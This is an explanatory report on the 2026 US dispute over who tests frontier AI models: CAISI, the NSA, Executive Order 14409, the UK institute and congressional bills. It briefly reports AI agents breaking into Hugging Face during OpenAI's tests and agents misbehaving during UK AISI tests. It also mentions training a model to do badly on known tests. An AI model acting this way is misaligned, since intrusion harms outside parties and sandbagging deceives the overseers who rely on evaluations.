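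CAISI gained its widest access to companies that same month. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* noted that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* described a similar arrangement between the company and the British institute.

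CAISI's leadership was much less stable. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and some officials thought he was removed because of his time there. His successor, Chris Fall, had just started when he announced the agreements.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

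In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. At the end of that month the NSA and CAISI had access to it but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Concern about the model led officials towards a formal system for testing similar models.

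President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours before the ceremony. He signed a revised version privately on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* works as follows:

1. The Treasury Secretary, the defence secretary acting through the Director of NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA have 60 days to set up the system.
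2. They must consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. They must also consult the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.
3. They develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
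4. The Director of NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
5. The agencies design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a company ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies as covered.
6. The company may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners".
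7. The government and the company work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March.

Commerce must be consulted on the design of the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it on the determination. Commerce also has no right of appeal to the President, unlike the military under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. Lutnick, like any cabinet member, could still raise the matter with Trump.

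The order is unclear about what the NSA's director determines. The sentence that gives him the power comes right after the one about the threshold, so he may only set the threshold. DiMolfetta and Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* both take it to mean that he decides which models exceed it. If he only sets the threshold, another official might apply it to each model, but the order names nobody to do this. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because the test is classified and the NSA helps to run it.

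Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new AI model. A company can decline to take part, or release a model while the government is still testing it. The order has no procedure for handling a disagreement about a dangerous result. But the government has other powers, and it used export controls against Anthropic within weeks of the signing. Companies may therefore feel less free to refuse, even though testing is voluntary.

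BGR, a lobbying firm, describes two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in industry had wanted 14. The draft also required direct consultation with the director of NIST, whereas the signed order routes consultation through the Commerce Secretary. That brings a cabinet member into the discussion, but it also means that NIST, the testers' parent agency, is represented by a politician with other interests to consider. BGR wrote that Trump rejected the draft, reportedly because of concerns raised by David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

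The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, while CAISI also evaluates biological and chemical dangers. The order does not assign that work to any other agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work.

### The companion memorandum

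On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In it, he tells them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and asks the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies protect their technology. According to Horizon, this help could include joint red-teaming, vetting employees, and improving security at data centres.

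The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department. The Department of Energy has no tasks in the executive order but several in the memorandum, including work on secure computing facilities. Its weapons laboratories already have classified buildings and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, so Horizon thought they might take over some evaluations if CAISI's role shrank.

Together the two documents make the NSA both a tester of AI models and a customer for them. The agency was already using versions of Mythos by August. Current and former officials told the New York Times that it was using the model to test the defences of American military networks, and studying how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that uses a model for real work is likely to understand its abilities well, but it may also want to keep a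 dangerous ability secret if that ability helps its operations. The official who has to weigh these interests also leads Cyber Command, so he has a military use for such models.

### The dispute between Commerce and the security officials

Commerce and the national security aides were already competing for the work before Trump signed the order. In May the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, proposed putting model evaluation under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The Washington Post's unnamed sources described the conflict as a knife fight. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) thought the intelligence agencies should take part in the process but not control it, since they have less expertise in matters such as biological weapons.

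That view had some support in Congress. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be useful for hacking. He also wanted Commerce to have a role, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

CAISI removed the announcement of its three new agreements from its website a few days after publishing it. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered the removal while officials completed the executive order. CAISI continued testing, and the removal was not evidence that the companies had withdrawn.

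Unnamed sources also revealed the halt to CAISI's public reports in June. According to the Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Speaking on the record, a White House spokeswoman did not deny the halt and said that many agencies were contributing to the President's plans and working closely together.

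OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company valued the centre's technical skill, but it also had a commercial interest in the outcome. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if security officials considered a model risky.

In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and publish as much of its research as possible. He praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise. He argued that publishing would let researchers outside government build on CAISI's results and let businesses learn about security flaws in Chinese models before adopting them.

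The halt seems to have been narrower than the first reports suggested, or to have ended soon for some subjects. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) the same month. NIST's news page has since listed guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI models. These publications show that AP's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. But both July assessments were of Chinese models, and the public has seen no comparable assessment of a new American model since the halt.

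### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

CAISI played little part in the government's most forceful actions towards AI companies in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, describes the centre as only peripherally involved in the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The export-control decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. But according to Transformer, it came out of a struggle among people close to the President, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick appears to have had less influence than the others. Bessent and Wiles later pressed his department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the models.

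Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before Anthropic took it offline. He also held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Much of this reconstruction relies on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and people who lose an argument inside a government often tell journalists that nobody listened to the experts. Still, no account has described CAISI's role as decisive.

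The export-control dispute also caused parts of the NSA to temporarily lose access to Mythos 5. The government had just put the agency at the centre of model testing, but a decision by another department could still cut off its access to a model.

CAISI may have regained some influence afterwards. Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. Horizon had noted that Commerce was becoming more central again in the weeks after the order. It also cited reports that the NSA's AI Security Center was working with CAISI on evaluations, so the staff who do the testing may cooperate better than their superiors do.

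### The framework of August 2026

The government finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, close to the order's deadline. A White House official said it would test whether models could find vulnerabilities, break into outside networks or take actions useful in a cyberattack. But Yeshiva World News' *AI OVERSIGHT* reported that the White House had not disclosed the standards, what would count as failure, or whether companies would face consequences for staying out. The White House also had not announced when testing would begin or whether it would publish the results. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the measures as secret and reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

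Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold covers a few models or most new ones, and a smaller developer cannot tell in advance whether the government will want to see its next model. Keeping the individual tests secret is easier to defend, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them.

The White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference that the government wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice worldwide. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) pointed out that this left open how the administration would assess the security of the technology it was promoting. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded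 it, so a test before release would be more useful for such a model than for one that stays on its developer's computers.

Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He described many conversations with the leading developers but did not name them. DiMolfetta explained that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a model on government computers, or receiving one for security testing. Kosiba did not say whether any company had supplied an unreleased model, and his remarks did not show that the new programme was fully operating.

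His request goes further than the order, under which the government gets access only to covered models and only if the developer agrees. The request may reflect the NSA's needs as a customer under NSPM-11 more than its duties as a tester. A company may be willing to let the agency test a model for dangers but not use it for espionage.

### The White House moves closer

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he had begun to call "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* named its four leaders:

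- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads it
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office

The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, and none of its leaders comes from the Commerce Department. Trump gave it the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, which is close to CAISI's role as their main contact. The announcement did not take that role away from CAISI, so companies may now have two offices that both claim to speak for the government. Ferguson and Kupor give the force a civilian side, although neither runs an agency that tests models.

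NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers and assessments of foreign models among CAISI's duties under its new name. NIST also puts the centre in charge of "unclassified evaluations" of dangers to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The division of work is fairly clear on paper. The civilian centre leads the unclassified tests and the NSA leads the classified cyber benchmark, with other agencies helping both. This division leaves open what happens if an unclassified test and a classified one give different results for the same model.

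AP reported on 8 November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is therefore less certain than the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced himself.

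Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closer ties to the President could bring the centre prominence and money. Their argument is reasonable given Transformer's account of the summer, in which CAISI's distance from the White House had left it with little influence. But an informal line of reporting does not protect testers whose findings are unwelcome. AP described no case in which the White House had changed a result.

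CAISI had nobody in a strong position to object. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director ever since. This dual-hat arrangement arose from a vacancy. The head of Naval Reactors also holds two posts, but he has an eight-year term and a large staff. CAISI's acting director also has to run a measurement agency, and leads a centre that lost two directors in one year.

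### Budget and staff on both sides of the Atlantic

AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriated. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems.

The two comparisons of CAISI's budget with that of the UK AI Security Institute are consistent once the loan is taken into account. AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, which is just under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million. The British institute therefore probably has between $80 million and $90 million a year, and it has more than three times CAISI's staff.

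| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The civilian science and technology department |
| Yearly money | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Head in autumn 2026 | The head of NIST, as acting director | Henry de Zoete |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Links to security agencies | TRAINS taskforce; work with the NSA's AI Security Center | Partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre; an earlier interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ |
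| Public work since June 2026 | Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3; guidance on incidents | Assessment of Kimi K3; report on agents' behaviour during its own tests |

Money does not explain the whole difference between CAISI and the British institute. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Yet the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer problems, or it may have reported them privately or in classified form, so the documents are better evidence of the British institute's work than of CAISI's failure.

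### How Britain combines civilian leadership with intelligence expertise

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is a civilian organisation with intelligence expertise. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps the public and companies defend their networks.

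These links give the institute some access to secret knowledge without putting an intelligence agency in charge. They can also give intelligence agencies access to models. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to it through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In Washington at that time, the NSA and CAISI each had access, while CISA had none. A developer may find it simpler to deal with one civilian body than with several agencies separately, provided that the institute shares what it gets.

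Like CAISI, UK AISI has no power to regulate companies and tests their models only by agreement. It has reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have made wider agreements with the British government that include commitments to work with the institute. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Transformer found that UK AISI has more influence within the British government than CAISI has within the US government, because regulators and other agencies use UK AISI's results in their work.

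UK AISI also publishes more about what it learns. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used two years of tests, beginning in November 2023, to show the public how the models' abilities were changing. In July 2026 the institute and CAISI found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July, trailed the leading American models in cyber capabilities. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by the 27th. In August the institute disclosed that agents had misbehaved during its own tests. This is perhaps better evidence of its openness, since the disclosure could only embarrass the testers.

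Its weakness is that it depends on foreign companies and, increasingly, on their government. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the American government had tested them. Politico's report, which Enikos covered in Greek as *ΗΠΑ*, relied on two unnamed sources, a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models.

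Anthropic appears to have complied. It offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, not to the institute, and said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have access. He added that it still received some of the world's most capable models before release, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

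## Proposals to share AI model evaluation between civilian and defence bodies

Between June and December 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and think tanks put forward about a dozen plans for changing who tests American AI models. None appears to have become law by early December. Most would leave testing to civilian bodies, usually in the Commerce Department. A few would give defence bodies a separate task, such as testing the models or choosing the testers, but none would put civilian and defence officials jointly in charge. The plans differ most over whether an official could stop a company from releasing a model.

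### OpenAI's plan for a stronger CAISI

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order on model testing. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asks Congress to make CAISI permanent by law. Once the centre has enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need an evaluation before public release:

1. CAISI tests the model's abilities and safeguards within a period fixed by statute.
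2. It recommends changes but cannot approve or block the release.
3. The developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
4. If CAISI misses the deadline because it lacks people or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the defence and intelligence agencies would lend experts to CAISI and share data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would also get access to classified computers. The blueprint never names the NSA, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, concluded that OpenAI wants to avoid concentrating power in that agency. This is plausible, since OpenAI gives CAISI every important task, but the company does not state it as an aim.

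Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. OpenAI does not specify who would choose the director, or who would settle a dispute between CAISI and an agency that was slow to lend its experts. Such disputes would not delay a model's release, because no agency could veto it.

The plan relies mainly on publicity. A company that ignored CAISI's advice would have to admit it, and its customers could draw their own conclusions. OpenAI also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised evaluation, which would give developers another reason to cooperate.

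The fourth step is the weak point because CAISI, with about $10 million a year and no permanent director, would probably miss many deadlines, and each missed deadline would let a model through. OpenAI tries to avoid this by asking Congress to build up the centre first, but then the requirement might not begin for years. The company also has a commercial interest in the design, which would leave it in control of its releases and replace state laws on the same risks with federal rules.

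### Research centres as outside assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) interprets the executive order as putting the NSA's director in charge of both setting the threshold for a covered model and deciding which models cross it. If the NSA's benchmark left out a kind of attack, nobody outside the agency would have the access and expertise to notice. The federation therefore proposes adding an assessor between the developers and the agencies.

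The Defence Department would choose the assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which do research for government sponsors under long-term contracts. The federation suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

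NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The order has no such criteria, so a hospital network or power company cannot tell whether it might qualify.

The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the federation argues that they would have no financial stake in how a developer's model performed. That makes them independent of the AI companies but not of the Defence Department, which would select them and pays for much of their work. The NSA is part of the same department, so a centre that found a serious fault in the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its own sponsor. Letting the Commerce or Energy Department choose one of the assessors would reduce this problem.

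Adding an assessor also takes time. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model, so if a centre needed ten, the agencies would have twenty left. The federation considers this manageable because the centres would not have to build new facilities or recruit an entirely new staff.

### More money for CAISI, or a new home

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. Transformer reported that the draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI. If that is a yearly sum, the centre would have slightly more funding than its British counterpart. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

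CAISI's work would also change, as it would license and supervise private organisations that audit AI models. A frontier developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. CAISI would thus become closer to a regulator of testers, able to influence the quality of the tests but not whether a model is released. De Mooy saw the draft as an attempt to use audits, security testing and disclosure to repair the executive order's lack of accountability.

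The draft included an unrelated clause that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Transformer judged that this clause had "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

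The House Science Committee held a drafting session in late June on a more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would write CAISI's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted to add more, but a procedural rule kept the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more". A legal basis would also make it harder for a President to abolish the centre by order.

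The same bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should move to another office or a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and whether it needs more powers and money. Two people familiar with the committee's discussions said that some members had also considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War (the administration's name for the defence department) or State. These members worried that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

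The Energy Department looks the most promising of the three. It has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and it would keep the tests in a civilian department. But its weapons laboratories are far larger than CAISI and might absorb it. In the War Department, CAISI and the NSA would answer to the same secretary, who could settle their disputes quickly, but the government would lose its second opinion from outside the military. The State Department knows how to negotiate with foreign governments, which would help with disputes such as Britain's loss of early access to models, but running technical tests is far from its usual work.

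These ideas come from private conversations, and Transformer did not report how a director would be appointed, results published or disputes settled. It did not expect CAISI to leave NIST soon.

### Bills that would let officials stop a release

The American AI Security Act divides the work between the Commerce Department and the NSA more sharply than any of the other plans. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Defence Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA their models before release, and again after a substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

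The NSA would have 30 days to test a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. The NSA would thus have something close to a concurrence right, while Commerce would write the rules but have no reported say over any particular model. The tests would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality, so it would presumably need help from departments with more expertise.

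Three other bills put the power to block a model in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop an unacceptably dangerous one.
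- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and leave the testing to independent organisations.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which goes well beyond testing. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls these powers "targeted" and says they are reserved for serious and immediate dangers.

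The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it as potentially the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws in place. By the end of the month, she had not published the full text, and Obernolte had not formally joined her on the revision.

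The AI Kill Switch Act would let another department, Homeland Security, order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. The department would first have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials, but they could not block the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The July breach that prompted the bill might therefore have fallen outside it, because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

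Other members of Congress would create a new civilian body. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and their bills would halt advanced AI development until the department had staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would create a charter authority modelled on bank supervision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the authority would manage federal testing and get its money from charter fees, which would protect it from budget cuts but make it depend on the companies it supervises.

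Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. A draft bill the company had been circulating leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that included independent tests and government authority to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also lists a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

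The table compares the plans with the most detail on testing. "None reported" means public accounts of a bill mention no such rule, though the bill's full text may contain one.

| Proposal | Who chooses the testers | Who decides on release | What becomes public | Rule for a dispute between Commerce and the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI uses its own staff and borrowed experts | The developer | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | None; neither can block |
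| Federation of American Scientists' plan | The Defence Department designates research centres | Cleared agencies classify the model; the order leaves release to the developer | Criteria for trusted partners | None reported |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer hires an auditor licensed by CAISI | The developer | Disclosures by developers | None reported |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA does the testing | The developer, generally after carrying out the NSA's recommendations | None reported | The NSA prevails on most models; none reported for the regulations |
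| SAFE AI Act | The government embeds evaluators | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it | Disclosures by developers | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The Commerce regulator | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The developer, unless the Commerce regulator blocks it | Disclosures by developers | None reported |

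Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January. The Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then control the agenda. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identified openings for bipartisan laws, but described their timing and scope as uncertain because of divided government.

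Authority is also divided within Congress. The House sent the American AI Security Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A committee that oversees the NSA will probably want the NSA to do the testing, and one that oversees Commerce will prefer CAISI.

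### The missing proposal for joint leadership

None of these plans would create joint leadership in the strict sense, which could mean co-directors from Commerce and the defence department, one official with posts at both CAISI and the NSA, or a charter like those of the National Reconnaissance Office. No detailed public plan for such an arrangement seems to have been part of the 2026 debate, although a less prominent one may exist.

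The closest existing arrangement is TRAINS, the taskforce of testing agencies that CAISI leads. NIST also tasks CAISI with coordinating evaluations with the Defence Department and the intelligence agencies. Neither arrangement makes an NSA official responsible for CAISI's conclusions, or a CAISI official responsible for the NSA's.

An office run by two directors with equal access to all the results would have some advantages. Neither director could blame a bad decision on information the other had withheld. Developers would also deal with one office, whereas now they may hear from CAISI, the NSA and the White House in the same week.

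But the two sides would start out very unequal. The NSA could withdraw its experts and computers, and it could eventually replace nearly everything CAISI has. CAISI also lost two permanent directors in 2026, so a co-director from the NSA might have had three different partners in one year.

A dual-hat director leading both bodies, as at the NSA and Cyber Command, would avoid deadlock, but neither body would have its own head to defend its view when the director decided against it. That is a serious drawback if the purpose of having two bodies is to hear both views.

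### Arguments over who should lead

Supporters of a defence lead first point out that the NSA knows which weaknesses foreign hackers look for and can test a model against networks that it is not allowed to describe to outsiders. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. OpenAI responds that the NSA's experts can work on tests that CAISI leads.

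Borrowed experts solve the problem only while their agency is willing to lend them. An agency short of specialists will keep the best for its own work, and a civilian director with no authority over them can do little about it. However, CAISI already has some of the best technical staff in Washington, and it lacks influence and money more than ability. I find the argument from secrets a convincing reason for the NSA to run the classified cyber tests, but a much weaker reason for it to decide about everything else.

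Many of the possible harms do not involve hacking. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wants the test for covered models to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as models that speed up AI research on their own. She warns that the government may otherwise not see such risks until they appear. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

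Congress could widen the tests without changing who leads them, as the American AI Security Act would do in part, but the NSA would still not be an authority on biology or consumer fraud. A civilian lead outside all three agencies could draw on the health and energy departments for some subjects and on the NSA for others.

A civilian body can also publish more easily. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times thought CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing results with researchers if security agencies gained more control. The White House stopped a civilian agency from publishing that June, which weakens this argument a little. Only a legal duty to publish would protect a civilian body's openness from officials who object.

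The Commerce Department also has conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* places the department at the centre of efforts to spread American AI and sell it abroad, and recommends a new laboratory within it, partly to support exports. Such a department may not welcome a finding that the country's best-selling model is dangerous. This is a good reason to give CAISI's director some protection from dismissal, whichever department the centre belongs to.

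Classification may affect companies more than the executive order was meant to. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom thezvi quotes, fears that secret testing will become a licensing system in practice. A developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its model passes and cannot challenge the result in public, so its safest course is to wait until an official indicates approval. If enough companies wait, the government will have a licensing system that Congress never voted for. Ball prefers mostly unclassified testing by CAISI for this reason.

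Companies wait because they fear what else the government might do, such as impose export controls. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence, and secrecy alone doesn't force anyone to wait. Moving the tests to CAISI would leave companies' fear of government action in place. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of how the administration behaves now. A company might even prefer an open licence with written criteria and a right of appeal. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever oversaw it.

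De Mooy would apply the export-control approach to AI models. The government would publish a threshold based on a simple measure, such as the computing power used in training, and review every model above it, while keeping the detailed benchmark classified. The Sanders and Casar bills use such a threshold, starting at 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can check such a rule before training begins. A common estimate multiplies the number of a model's parameters, the internal values it learns, by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, this gives

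6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

so the model would need a review. The measure is crude, since better methods let smaller models do more each year, and a dangerous one could slip under the line. Officials would have to lower the figure or add a public test of ability.

The NSA both sets the threshold and judges whether it is met. Many regulators similarly write and apply their own standards, so this double role is less unusual than its critics suggest. But most regulators publish their standards, invite comments on drafts and leave records that courts or journalists can examine later. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts these practices, which are normal for medicines and vehicles, with the order's reliance on an intelligence agency. An outside assessor, or a requirement to give Congress a classified account of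 every decision, would make up for some of the missing scrutiny.

Finally, the NSA wants to use the models it tests. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) links the agency's testing talks with developers to its plans to acquire the best AI more quickly. This interest could bias its judgement. The agency might rate a useful model as dangerous so that few others get it. It might also stay quiet about a weakness the model found in foreign software, because the manufacturer could fix it if told, and the agency would lose a way to spy.

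The US government already deals with this conflict in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where several agencies, including the Commerce Department, discuss whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The NSA takes part but doesn't decide alone. A similar rule for AI tests would let the NSA keep using the models while others decided what to tell the developer about them.

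### A disputed model

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model on 1 March and plans to release it publicly on 31 March. On 12 March CAISI finds the risks acceptable because the safeguards stopped nearly all of its testers' attempts at misuse. On 15 March the NSA finds in classified tests that the model's hacking abilities exceed the threshold.

Both findings could be correct, because CAISI judged the model with its safeguards working, while the NSA measured what someone might do after getting past them. Crossing the threshold makes a model "covered" but does not by itself mean it is too dangerous to release.

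#### Under the present order

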